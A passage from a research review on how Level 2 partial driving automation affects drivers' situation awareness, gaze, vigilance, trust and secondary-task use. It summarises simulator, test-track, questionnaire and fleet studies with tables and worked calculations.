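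In an invented example, the time to collision must not fall below 2 seconds, and the expected minimum is 0.5 seconds plus 0.03 seconds for each percentage point of awareness, give or take 0.6 seconds. A driver with a score of 50% has an expected minimum of 2 seconds. Scores below 30% are judged unsafe because the whole range is under 2 seconds, and scores above 70% are judged safe because the whole range is over 2 seconds. Scores in between get no verdict. If the uncertainty doubles to 1.2 seconds, the zone without a verdict widens to between 10% and 90%.

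De Zwart and colleagues think this zone is probably too wide currently for the thresholds to be useful, and the correlations in the meta-analyses seem to support them. They hope to narrow it by studying other influences on safety, such as reaction time, and by weighting what drivers need to know. A driver who knows 90% of what is going on but misses a car on a collision course is in more danger than one who has noticed only that car.

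The weights could depend on how soon something might cause a crash, on whether a question concerns perception or the higher levels, and on what the driver is about to do. For example, the left lane matters more to a driver who is about to swerve into it. De Zwart and colleagues suggest comparing rankings from expert drivers, gaze recordings and calculations of vehicle paths. They also warn researchers against giving a car extra weight because it later swerved, if nobody could have known at the time that it would.

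One threshold would probably not fit every situation. Van den Beukel and van der Voort compared three display concepts and found that the best one in hazardous scenarios was the worst in critical ones, where drivers had to intervene.

Endsley argues that no level of awareness below 100% is sufficient, because accidents could still happen above any lower threshold, and thinks the aim should be to maximise awareness. But accidents can also happen to a driver who knows everything relevant, so this objection applies to a threshold of 100% too. A limit on acceptable risk seems unavoidable. Attention is also limited, so a driver who tries to notice everything, including cars on the opposite carriageway, has less attention for the lorry on the slip road. De Zwart and colleagues advise that, until researchers can establish a criterion for sufficient awareness, they should measure safety directly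 as well as awareness, and not call one interface safer than another on awareness scores alone.

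## How partial automation weakens awareness

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. On average, supervising the car was about as mentally demanding as driving it, and drivers looked at the road less, even though a car that steers and keeps its own distance should leave them more attention for the traffic.

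### Workload and gaze

The analysis uses standardised mean changes, which put different measures on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Size of difference | Under Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | No significant change |
| Workload, self-ratings | 0.23 | Lower, but not significantly |
| Workload, behavioural tests | 0.13 | Slightly higher |
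| Gaze, all measures | 0.51 | Shifts away from areas relevant to driving |
| Gaze at the road and mirrors | 0.62 | Less |
| Gaze at the instrument panel | 0.66 | More |
| Other gaze away from the road | 0.40 | More |

The measures behind the overall workload result disagree. Nearly all the behavioural results came from the detection response task, in which the driver responds as fast as possible to a light, sound or vibration presented every three to five seconds. Researchers usually treat slow responses as a sign of high workload, but Biondi has argued that people also respond slowly when they have too little to do and disengage. The slower responses under Level 2 could therefore mean either that supervising the automation is demanding or that drivers have disengaged from supervising it.

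In a study by Stapel and others, drivers who were used to Level 2 automation rated it as less demanding than manual driving, but the participants as a group responded more slowly to test signals while using it.

Drivers rated manual driving as considerably harder than automated driving when they had a secondary task in both modes (0.58), but there was almost no difference without one (0.06). Automation seems to free some capacity, but drivers may notice this mainly when they have something else to do.

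The gaze results also conflict. Biondi and Jajo studied 30 drivers on real roads and found that they spent more time looking away under Level 2. Gaspar and Carney studied ten drivers and found longer glances at the touchscreen but no increase in the average total time off the road. In a simulator study by Gonçalves and others, drivers looked at the centre of the road equally in both modes. Still, the average shift in gaze was similar on roads and in simulators. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in the gaze results, though they did find it in the workload results.

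Some of this shift may reflect good supervision. The analysis counts a wider horizontal spread of gaze as looking at areas irrelevant to driving, but checking the next lane also widens the spread. It counts glances at the instrument panel the same way, although the panel often shows whether the automation is on. The drop in looking at the road and mirrors is more worrying because it is harder to explain as good supervision.

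### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe these effects by saying that automation takes drivers "out of the loop". The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and people have used it both for drivers who are not steering and for drivers who are not paying attention. A working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan tried to settle its meaning. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, define three states:

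- **In the loop:** the driver physically controls the car and monitors the situation.
- **On the loop:** the driver does not physically control the car but does monitor the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not they physically control the car.

A driver who steers by hand while lost in thought is therefore also out of the loop. A Level 2 car requires the driver to stay on the loop.

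To monitor, the driver has to pay attention and also understand how the situation will develop, including what the automation is doing. On a familiar road, this doesn't have to take conscious effort. The states are regions on a continuum, so a driver can be partly in the loop, as when a car steers but passes forces back through the wheel.

This definition builds comprehension and projection into monitoring, so saying that a driver lost awareness because they were out of the loop explains very little. Merat and colleagues also suggest assuming that drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would in manual driving. Used alone, this test would repeat the circular argument Flach warned about, but they add that researchers should check monitoring separately. A useful explanation has to identify what stopped the driver from monitoring well. At least four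 possible causes affect different parts of awareness.

| What changes | Effect on the driver | Parts of awareness most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking no longer provide feedback | Feels less of what the car is doing | Perception of the car's motion; projection of its path |
| Vigilance declines | Detects fewer hazards, and more slowly | Perception; comprehension of which vehicles are hazardous |
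| The driver searches less for early cues | Misses signs of what others are about to do | Projection |
| Trust grows | Checks less and expects the car to cope | Perception; projection of what the car will do |

The last column is partly inference, since few studies of Level 2 have measured all three parts of awareness separately.

### Lost feedback from steering and braking

A driver who steers by hand feels a side wind through the wheel and feels how the car responds to each correction, so they can sense a change in the car's behaviour before seeing it. Merat and colleagues cite experiments by Wickens and Kessel from around 1980, in which people who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in a system's response and recovered less well.

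Steering also helps drivers predict the car's path, because they know how they have just steered. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (2021) proposes that automation removes this signal and leaves drivers less certain of the path. They may look further ahead to compensate. This hypothesis would explain why drivers neglect the road just in front of the car even when they have no other task.

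The loss of steering also changes the order in which drivers look at things. Schnebelen and colleagues recorded 12 people on a simulated motorway, once driving manually and once with automation, and analysed 17 minutes of each drive. The share of time they looked at the centre of the road fell from 67% when driving manually to 41% with automation. About a third of the difference went to the side screens and about a tenth to the mirrors, although neither increase was statistically significant.

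The researchers then used gaze to estimate whether the automation was on. They divided the driver's view into 13 areas and calculated the share of time spent looking at each, plus the probability that gaze would move from each area to any other or stay there. This gave 13 shares and 169 transition probabilities per drive. A regression model turned them into a score, where 1 meant manual driving and −1 meant automation.

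Time spent looking at the road centre was a rough guide, with three of the 24 drives on the wrong side of zero and a mean squared error of 0.42. Using the share of time spent looking at each area halved the error and put every drive on the correct side. Using only gaze transitions between areas reduced the error to 0.04. In manual driving, drivers kept returning their gaze to the road centre after looking elsewhere. With automation, their gaze more often moved directly between other areas, such as from the left of the road to the right.

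This suggests that steering gives drivers a regular reason to look back at the road, and that they quickly lose the habit when they stop steering. Measuring only the total time spent looking at the road would miss part of this change. But a model with 182 indicators and only 24 drives can easily pick up patterns that would not hold for other people. The researchers also presented the car as Level 3, so the drop from 67% to 41% may be larger than it would be for drivers who had to supervise the car.

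### Declining vigilance

People find it hard to keep watching for rare events. In *Boring But Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) asked 117 people to identify hazardous vehicles in a 45-minute driving video, as if supervising a partially automated car. Over time, participants detected fewer hazards, responded more slowly and became worse at telling hazardous vehicles from harmless ones. Their comprehension seems to have declined as well as their perception.

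The experiment also tested whether this decline occurs because watching uses up people's attention or because they disengage when they have too little to do. An added task should worsen the decline in the first case and reduce it in the second. One group had an occasional task unrelated to driving, another had a driving-related task, and a control group had neither. The decline was smallest in the group with the unrelated task. This fits the idea that people disengage, but if having too little to do were the whole explanation, the driving-related task should have helped too. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes contribute.

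They suggest that short, infrequent breaks with an unrelated task could help drivers stay vigilant. This does not make texting safe. A break takes attention while it lasts, and the participants were watching a video, so they had no car to take over if something went wrong.

Vigilance can also decline during manual driving, which can be monotonous, so studies need to test whether it declines faster under Level 2 automation. In an experiment by Greenlee and others, drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, they did about as well with automation as without it, but with automation their performance declined faster and they gave more false alarms. A shorter experiment might therefore find no problem.

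Results from the detection response task are less consistent. Three of the studies in Vasta and Biondi's analysis found that responses slowed more over time under Level 2 than in manual driving, but McDonnell and others found that they became faster under Level 2 and did not change in manual driving. Vigilance probably declines faster when drivers only supervise, but it is uncertain how much faster and after how long.

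### Searching for early cues

When traffic slows in front of a van, a driver who notices can predict that the van will brake, even before its brake lights come on. A driver supervising automation might stop looking for such signs because the car will respond to the van. Merat and colleagues list missed checks of mirrors and pedestrian crossings among the possible consequences of automation. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) mentions fewer glances at safety-critical areas during hands-off Level 2 driving.

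Other experiments found no such loss. In a 2022 simulator study by He and others, which Vasta and Biondi include, people using Level 2 spent more time than manual drivers looking at both anticipatory cues and a secondary task. Samuel and others compared 36 young drivers and found no difference in how they looked ahead to potential hazards. These results make it doubtful that partial automation generally makes drivers search less.

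Partial automation may have more effect on what drivers do after finding a cue. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people on simulated city streets at 30 mph. Each person drove four times, by day and after dark, with and without automation. Every drive included six potential hazards, three of which turned into real ones, such as a pedestrian who walked up to the road and then crossed it. The researchers told participants that the car could not detect or respond to hazards.

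Drivers first looked at the real hazards at about the same time in both modes. They looked at one pedestrian, who stopped at the kerb, about half a second earlier with automation. But with automation they braked or steered later for all three real hazards.

| Hazard | Manual | Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the event | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
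| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres during a delay of 0.97 seconds. Drivers using automation were also less likely to respond to pedestrians who approached the road but stopped before reaching it. Manual drivers tended to slow down in case a pedestrian stepped out, while drivers supervising the automation more often waited to see whether one did.

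Drivers may have predicted what might happen and still acted late. Their hands were off the wheel, so they needed longer to act. The researchers had also asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to intervene for a pedestrian who might stop. Both explanations seem plausible, and either could account for the delay without a loss of awareness. The result still shows the limits of measuring when drivers first look at a hazard, since the gaze data alone would have suggested that automation did little harm.

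### Trust that grows with smooth operation

Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. One is that the better a system works, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Drivers likewise have more reason to stop checking the automation after each trip without a problem.

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022 about two Level 2 systems. Autopilot was an established system for motorways, while FSD Beta was unfinished, made frequent mistakes and also worked on other roads. Forty-six people described taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot, mostly because it had worked reliably for so long. Fifteen mentioned letting their minds wander or becoming drowsy, and some had nodded off.

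Neither theme emerged for FSD Beta. Instead, 25 people said it increased their workload because they had to be ready for it to do something wrong. One driver estimated using 80% of their normal attention with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta. Drivers seem to have been more careful with the worse system, but the comparison is only suggestive because city streets require more attention than motorways whichever system is on.

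Trust in the automation can make drivers look away from the road, and it can also change what they expect while they are watching. Reminders to watch the road would help mainly with the first problem.

### Looking without expecting to act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on a Swedish test track. In three experiments, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another car almost perfectly for half an hour. The lead car then swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a filled rubbish bag. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the test car braked by itself, and one driver slept through the event. Of the other 76 drivers, whose car neither braked nor warned them, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

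The researchers told all 76 drivers to supervise the car and intervene whenever needed, and reminded them if they looked away too much. Sixty had been told in a training session about a week earlier that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Thirty had to keep their hands on the wheel and got further reminders if they let go.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2020), the object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the leading car about 3 seconds later, and reappeared when that car swerved about 60 metres from it. At 70 km/h, this left about 3 seconds to steer or brake.

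Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the video of the 76 drivers and found that those who crashed were generally later to show surprise, take hold of the wheel, steer and brake. Some never touched the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel did not lead to earlier responses, and the crash rate was similar either way. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the dummy car than at the bag but did not steer any earlier, so noticing the obstacle sooner was not enough to speed up their steering.

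In the interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% had not realised they needed to intervene or had realised it too late. This suggests that most had perceived the obstacle, but their projection was wrong because they expected the car to stop or steer around it. Some drivers who had received only written instructions also said they had been unsure what they were expected to do as supervisors.

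The planning, decision and control model describes the same failure well. If the driver expects the car to avoid obstacles, a control glance at a bag in the lane reveals no mismatch with that expectation until the car fails to respond, when there may be no time left to act. By Merat and colleagues' definition, such a driver is out of the loop even with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, though a camera and a wheel sensor would class some such drivers as attentive.

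Tivesten and others found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the half-hour before the obstacle. Unusually concentrated gaze and slow responses to reminders were also associated with crashing. Drivers may need to watch the road for some time to understand how the car behaves, so looking up at the last moment may be too late.

The evidence on trust is weaker than it first appears. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but they rated their trust after the event. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag might report high trust as a reasonable explanation for not having reacted. Some participants also said that hitting an object in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous, and Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do.

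No group met the obstacle while driving manually, so the experiments cannot show exactly how many crashes the automation caused. But it is hard to believe that more than a quarter of alert drivers would steer straight into an object they were looking at, so the main conclusion, that drivers can see a threat and still rely on the car to avoid it, seems sound.

### Drivers who report seeing more

Some drivers appear to use their freed attention well. A 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues found that adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving could each improve or reduce situation awareness. It tended to improve when drivers had a reason to watch their surroundings and to get worse when they did something else. The review contained little on Level 2, but the same is plausibly true there. Consistent with this, drivers in He's study spent extra time on early cues, and drivers in the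 experiment by Lee and Gonçalves looked at a pedestrian earlier.

In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, 47 Tesla drivers reported being more aware with Autopilot than when driving manually, and about as many described taking their eyes off the road. Those who felt more aware said they no longer had to concentrate on keeping the car in its lane and could watch the surrounding traffic instead.

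These reports deserve some weight because the drivers had used Autopilot for more than two years on average, much longer than the half-hour of most experiments, and described a specific change in what they looked at. But Nordhoff and colleagues did not test the drivers' awareness. They also recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of participants were men, so the numbers do not show how common either experience is among drivers in general.

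Drivers' honest reports of their awareness can still differ from measurements of it because, as with SART, drivers can't take account of what they missed. An uneventful journey gives them little chance to find out, since a driver who has overlooked a car in the next lane arrives as safely on most motorway trips as one who has seen it. Drivers' confidence can therefore grow without their awareness improving.

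Drivers may also pay attention to the wrong things. One Tesla driver spent much of the time on Autopilot counting how many other drivers were using their phones. This driver was attending to the traffic and probably saw more than before, but that would not necessarily help them notice that a van ahead was about to brake. SAGAT questions about the van and the next lane might give quite different results from a general question about how aware the driver felt.

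Finally, most of these drivers described their awareness of other vehicles, whereas the people on the Swedish track misjudged what their own car would do. A driver with more time to look around may perceive more of the traffic and still expect the car to steer around a bag it has not detected.

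## How drivers regulate secondary tasks under partial automation

In 2019 Lin, Liu and colleagues applied the Würzburg levels to Level 2 driving in a pilot study, *Exploring the self-regulation of secondary task engagement in the context of partially automated driving*. According to Ebel and colleagues, the study found that, at the control level, drivers tended to pause the secondary task when a hazard was urgent. When it was less urgent, they continued the task but switched between it and the road more often.

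Both responses fit the model. A driver who pauses the secondary task returns to the decision level, while one who switches faster stays at the control level and checks the road more often. Suppose a driver alternates between looking at the phone for 1.5 seconds and at the road for 0.7 seconds, then sees brake lights far ahead and shortens the phone glances to 1 second. The share of time spent looking at the road rises from 32% to 41%, and the longest time spent looking away falls by a third.

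However, drivers can respond this way only to hazards they have noticed, and frequent switching between tasks does not always mean more monitoring. In *The Role of Attentional Networks in Secondary Task Engagement*, Lin, Xu and Zhang (2020) gave people a simplified monitoring task and a visual secondary task, and tested their attention separately. Those with a more efficient alerting network, which keeps a person ready for a signal, switched more often but spent less time monitoring. How often drivers look up may therefore depend partly on the individual, regardless of traffic.

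### General policies

People who use a phone during manual driving seem to regulate it mostly by choosing when to use it. *Mate I'm running 10min late* compared three ways of handling phone tasks: pulling over (strategic), choosing the situation (tactical) and pausing the task (operational). Tactical self-regulation was the most common and strategic self-regulation the least common.

Partial automation adds another possible policy, which is to switch the system on and do the secondary task while it is on. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) asked about this in an online questionnaire with 1,137 usable responses, reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*. Of those who answered the question, 15% agreed that they used their partially automated car because it gave them time for activities unrelated to driving, and 69% disagreed. Twenty-two percent agreed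 that they did other things while using it.

Respondents also rated how often they did various things in each mode, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| Activity | Manual | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the road | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Talking to passengers | 3.85 | 3.86 |
| Looking at the landscape | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| Texting | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| Watching videos | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Sleeping | 1.02 | 1.05 |

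The averages differ little, but the share who said they always monitored the road fell from 79% in manual driving to 62% with the system on. Eight people said they never monitored it with the system on, and seven said they slept at least occasionally. For most respondents, the system seems to have led them to do somewhat more of the secondary tasks they already did in manual driving.

The true change could be larger, because some respondents may have repeated what they had just read. Before answering, they read a description of partly automated cars which stated that the driver has to supervise and that "your eyes remain on the road". Even so, more than a third did not claim to monitor the road at all times.

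The change could also be due to road type. Drivers probably use these systems more on motorways than in town, and the questionnaire did not ask them to compare the same kind of road. Someone who texts only on quiet motorways might report more texting with the system on even if the system made no difference. The respondents were also unusual, since Nordhoff and colleagues recruited them through Tesla clubs and charging stations and among Toyota's European employees.

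Field trials follow the same drivers for weeks, so they can show whether policies loosen with experience, which a single questionnaire cannot. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel, relative to manual driving. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving. A later trial, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, was designed to repeat the analysis with 29 more people. Electronics360's *IIHS* (2024) describes a month-long study of the same system by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute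 of Technology, in which drivers were likely to check their phones or eat while using it.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* also found that drivers took up more secondary tasks as they got used to the car, but the rise did not depend on the driving condition. The foundation doubts that automation caused the rise and suggests that drivers became more comfortable doing other things in that particular car.

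This could happen in any trial with a borrowed car, which is why the comparison with manual driving matters. Reagan and colleagues made that comparison and found a difference, though with only ten people. The foundation found none, but that does not prove there isn't one. Drivers probably relax their policies as they get to know a car, but it is less certain how much of this is due to the automation.

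### Choosing when to start

At the decision level, a driver has to judge whether the next stretch of road leaves enough time for the task. In the Würzburg dissertation *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, Wandtner (2018) tested whether drivers judge this better when the car shows them what is coming. The dissertation concerns Level 3 automation, where the driver does not have to supervise.

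In the first of its four studies, 20 people drove 72 km on a simulated motorway that alternated between manual and automated sections of about 6 km. Every automated section ended at a sharp bend, and the system issued a takeover request 8 seconds before the car would have left its lane. A tablet offered 22 texting tasks, half in each mode, and drivers had 5 seconds to accept or reject each one. A display showed ten of the drivers the upcoming manual and automated sections and the distance left in the current one. The other ten saw only how much of the whole trip they had completed.

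On average, drivers accepted 9.7 of the 11 tasks offered during automation and 3.1 of the 11 offered during manual driving. They were also more selective about length in manual driving, accepting 35% of the short sentences but only 20% of the long ones. Preferring to do tasks during automation is good self-regulation at Level 3, but a Level 2 driver with the same preference would be neglecting the duty to supervise.

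Four of the tasks offered during automation would have overlapped with a takeover if accepted. Drivers without the preview accepted 36 of these 40 offers, and drivers with it accepted 29. All of the difference came from the short sentences.

| Tasks accepted just before a takeover | Without preview | With preview |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentences (30 characters) | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Long sentences (90 characters) | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

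The car offered the short sentences closer to the takeover, so the conflict was probably easier to see. With a long sentence, drivers had to estimate how long the typing would take and compare that with a distance in kilometres, which is roughly the judgement that Rauch's decision level requires. Wandtner suggests showing the time left as well as the distance. Practice may also have contributed, since the two short sentences came second and third and drivers had little experience of the task at the first offer.

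The preview had much less effect on drivers who had already started typing. After the takeover request, drivers with the preview continued 65% of the tasks they had started, compared with 76% for drivers without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Drivers finished about half of the tasks while the car was going through the bend. Their typical deviation in the lane was 23 centimetres when they stopped typing, close to the 20 centimetres for drivers with no task, and 44 centimetres when they continued.

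Wandtner's preferred explanation for why drivers carried on is task perseverance, the tendency to finish something once the end is near. Every sentence had about ten characters left when the request came. The results don't support the other obvious explanation, that drivers were weighing up the money. Drivers earned 10 cents for a short sentence and 30 for a long one, and lost the same amount if they started but did not finish. Giving up a long sentence therefore left them 60 cents worse off than completing it, compared with 20 cents for a short one. Yet they carried on with 63% of the long sentences and 85% of the short ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

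Incentives can still affect monitoring. In the experiments in NC State University's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025), driving-related questions improved monitoring when people had taken up a secondary task voluntarily, but had little effect when the task was demanding and rewarded. Drivers may also put less effort into an assigned task without telling anyone. *When Context Dominates* (2026) suggests that people who expect a critical takeover may do this so they can watch the road, which might explain why secondary tasks affected takeovers less than the type of hazard did.

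*Secondary task engagement and disengagement in the context of highly automated driving* (Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt, 2018), the journal version of the first study, links the extra refusals in the preview group to safer takeovers. The dissertation supports this link only indirectly. Drivers took over better when they had no task, but the two display groups did not differ significantly in takeover speed or quality.

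The main lesson for Level 2 is that drivers who choose well when to start a secondary task may still not stop in time. A Level 2 car could use the same preview to show the end of a mapped stretch of motorway, but it cannot warn the driver about a lorry that its sensors will miss.

### What drivers touch in real cars

In 2022, Ebel and colleagues studied 10,139 touchscreen sequences from 2,755 trips, recorded over three months in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. Employees also drove these cars for transfers and leisure. A sequence ended when the driver had not touched the screen for 10 seconds. The researchers did not assign any tasks.

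With adaptive cruise control and lane centring both on (Level 2), the odds that a sequence included the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds that it included a list were 1.6 times as high. Use of general buttons and the fixed bar for music and climate did not change significantly. The odds of using the map were about a third lower in bends than on straight roads. Ebel and colleagues suggest that drivers save visually complex tasks for when driving is easier.

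A year of data from the same fleet supports this. In *Multitasking while Driving*, Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang (2023) analysed 31,378 sequences and counted gestures. Under Level 2, drivers made 7% more taps per sequence, 73% more drags and 60% more multi-finger gestures. In bends they made 12% fewer taps, 34% fewer drags and 28% fewer multi-finger gestures. In both cases, drags and multi-finger gestures, which are more demanding, changed more than taps. Carsten and others found the reverse, with drivers persisting in the demanding tasks. Moving a map may be easier to put off than a task the driver is in the middle of.

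Some tactical results changed between the two studies. With adaptive cruise control alone, the odds rose for all six common screen elements in 2022 and for none of them in 2023. Under Level 2, the increase for maps shrank from 2.3 times to 1.6, and drivers became less likely to use the fixed bar. The researchers suspect changes to the software, which Mercedes updated regularly in these cars. Relying on the result for any single element would be unwise.

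The data also cover only periods when someone was using the screen, so they show what drivers touched but not how often they decided to use it. This affects how to interpret "tactical" here. Suppose a driver uses the screen ten times an hour in manual driving and five times an hour under Level 2, with two uses an hour for the map in both cases. The map's share doubles although the driver uses the screen half as often. The 2022 study's models therefore don't support its conclusion that partial automation makes drivers more likely to take up touchscreen tasks.

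Noble and colleagues recorded ordinary driving and looked at all kinds of secondary tasks. They found no significant change in tactical self-regulation when adaptive cruise control and lane centring were both on. Ebel and colleagues present this as disagreeing with their 2022 results, but the findings can both be true if drivers take up secondary tasks about as often as before and choose more demanding ones. The 2023 follow-up cites Noble and colleagues as reporting such a shift, towards high-risk tasks.

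Other studies found that drivers were more likely to take up secondary tasks with automation on. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* lists several, including one by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*. The same paper also reports that cameras recorded a visible distraction 52% of the time in ordinary driving. With a baseline that high, a modest increase would be hard to detect, and a change in the type of task might matter more.

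Drivers decide when to switch the automation on, which is a problem for all of these comparisons. If someone turns it on to look for a restaurant on the map, the data will show more map use under Level 2, even though the driver already wanted to use the map. In Nordhoff's questionnaire, about one in seven respondents said that having time for other activities was a reason they used the system.

### Glances at the touchscreen

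The Mercedes cars also tracked where drivers looked, which allowed Ebel and colleagues to study operational self-regulation. For each sequence they took the average length of the driver's glances at the touchscreen. Because a few glances were very long, they modelled the logarithm of this average. The 2022 model, with the glance in milliseconds, is:

log(mean glance) = 7.13 + 0.11 × Level 1 + 0.19 × Level 2 + trip effect + residual

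"Level 1" is 1 if only adaptive cruise control was on, "Level 2" is 1 if both systems were on, and each is 0 otherwise. The model also adjusts for each trip, because sequences from the same trip tend to be alike. In manual driving, it gives a typical glance of e^7.13 milliseconds, or about 1.25 seconds. Adaptive cruise control alone multiplies this by e^0.11, an increase of 12%. Level 2 multiplies it by e^0.19, an increase of about 20%, which brings the glance to 1.5 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 9 metres in the added time.

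A second model estimated the odds that a sequence contained at least one glance of more than 2 seconds. These odds were 2.7 times as high at Level 1 as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high at Level 2. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so how much the probability rises depends on its starting value.

| Assumed chance of a long glance in manual driving | Level 1 | Level 2 |
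|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 29% |
| 28% | 51% | 59% |
| 50% | 73% | 78% |

The middle row is the most realistic for these drivers, because the model's estimate for a typical manual trip is 28%. That gives odds of 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.63 gives 1.42, which converts to a probability of 1.42 ÷ 2.42, or 59%. A long glance was therefore about twice as likely under Level 2, although its odds were 3.6 times as high. Drivers also touched the screen more per sequence under Level 2, at least in the follow-up, and a longer sequence has more chances to include a long glance. This probably explains only a small part of the increase, since average glances also got longer.

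For Level 2, the follow-up found a larger effect on the average glance than before and the same effect on long glances. For Level 1, it found about the same effect on the average glance but a smaller effect on long glances.

| | 2022 study | 2023 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen sequences | 10,139 | 31,378 |
| Share of sequences under Level 2 | 7% | 36% |
| Mean glance, Level 1 | 12% longer | 11% longer |
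| Mean glance, Level 2 | 20% longer | 36% longer |
| Odds of a long glance, Level 1 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Odds of a long glance, Level 2 | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |

Ebel and colleagues caution against comparing the absolute numbers, because they changed how they processed the data. For the follow-up, they dropped 7,259 sequences in which the driver did not look at the road, reasoning that no regulation had taken place. Many of these sequences may have been single quick taps, but the filter also removed those in which a driver worked through a menu without once looking up, which are the clearest cases of failed self-regulation.

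Both studies also excluded sequences in which the automation level changed, so their results omit cases where a driver regulated, perhaps very well, by braking or switching the system off halfway through a search.

The drivers were employees with a special licence for prototypes, so they knew the cars better than most owners do. Naujoks and others found that people familiar with assistance systems were more likely to do secondary tasks while using them, which suggests that new owners might be more cautious, at least at first. Most of the variation in glances came from differences between trips. Because privacy rules prevented the researchers from telling drivers apart, they could not determine how much of that variation was due to the driver rather than the journey.

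### Other road studies of glances

Other studies of ordinary driving mostly agree that drivers look away more under Level 2, but they differ on whether individual glances get longer. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers spent less time looking at anything related to driving. Morando and colleagues (2019) found that drivers spent less time looking at the centre of the road, but that their glances away from it were not longer on average. Noble and colleagues also found no significant change in average glance length, although drivers looked away more often and made more glances of over 2 seconds. In a 2021 study of Tesla drivers around the moments when Autopilot disengaged, Morando and colleagues found longer glances, especially downwards and towards the centre screen, where the average grew by 0.3 seconds.

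Much of this disagreement may come from what each study counted as a glance. Ebel and colleagues counted only glances at the touchscreen while the driver was using it, so mirror checks could not mask a change in behaviour with the screen. They also had far more data. Their results are therefore better evidence about touchscreens, while the other studies are better evidence about how drivers divide their attention overall.

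Morando and others reported that the share of centre-screen glances longer than 2 seconds rose by 425% with Autopilot on. Ebel and colleagues compared this with a 263% increase in their own data, but their figure is for the odds that a sequence contains a long glance. The probability rose from 28% to 59%, an increase of about 110%. Both studies found that long glances became more common, but their percentages measure different things.

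### Sensible adjustment or failing self-regulation

Longer glances away from the road could be a reasonable response to an easier task. When drivers steer by hand, the car begins to drift as soon as they look down, and in Wierwille's model they look up after about 1.5 seconds because they become uneasy. If the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, less can go wrong in the same time, so the unease should build more slowly. A driver who accepts the same amount of uncertainty as when steering by hand would look away for longer.

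The Mercedes data give this view some support, because drivers still adjusted to the road with the automation on. The 2023 model implies the following average glances at speeds above 100 km/h:

| Above 100 km/h | Manual | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1.19 s | 1.62 s |
| Bend | 1.10 s | 1.42 s |

Drivers shortened their glances in bends by about 8% in manual driving and 12% under Level 2. So they still regulated their glances under Level 2, but those glances were longer to begin with. Even in a fast bend, glances under Level 2 were longer than glances on a straight road in manual driving.

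The problem with this defence is that a bend is demanding mainly because of the steering, which the car now does. The Level 2 driver is there for what the car cannot do, such as responding to an obstacle it has not detected. Lane centring does not make such an event less urgent, and any extra time spent looking down can delay the response by the same amount. In the track experiments by Victor and colleagues, drivers had about 3 seconds to act once the leading car had swerved away from the obstacle. In a quarter of the Level 2 sequences in the follow-up, the average glance lasted at least 2.7 seconds. A driver who looked down for 2.7 seconds just as the obstacle appeared would have about 0.3 seconds left to act. The corresponding glance in manual driving was 1.64 seconds, which would leave about 1.4 seconds.

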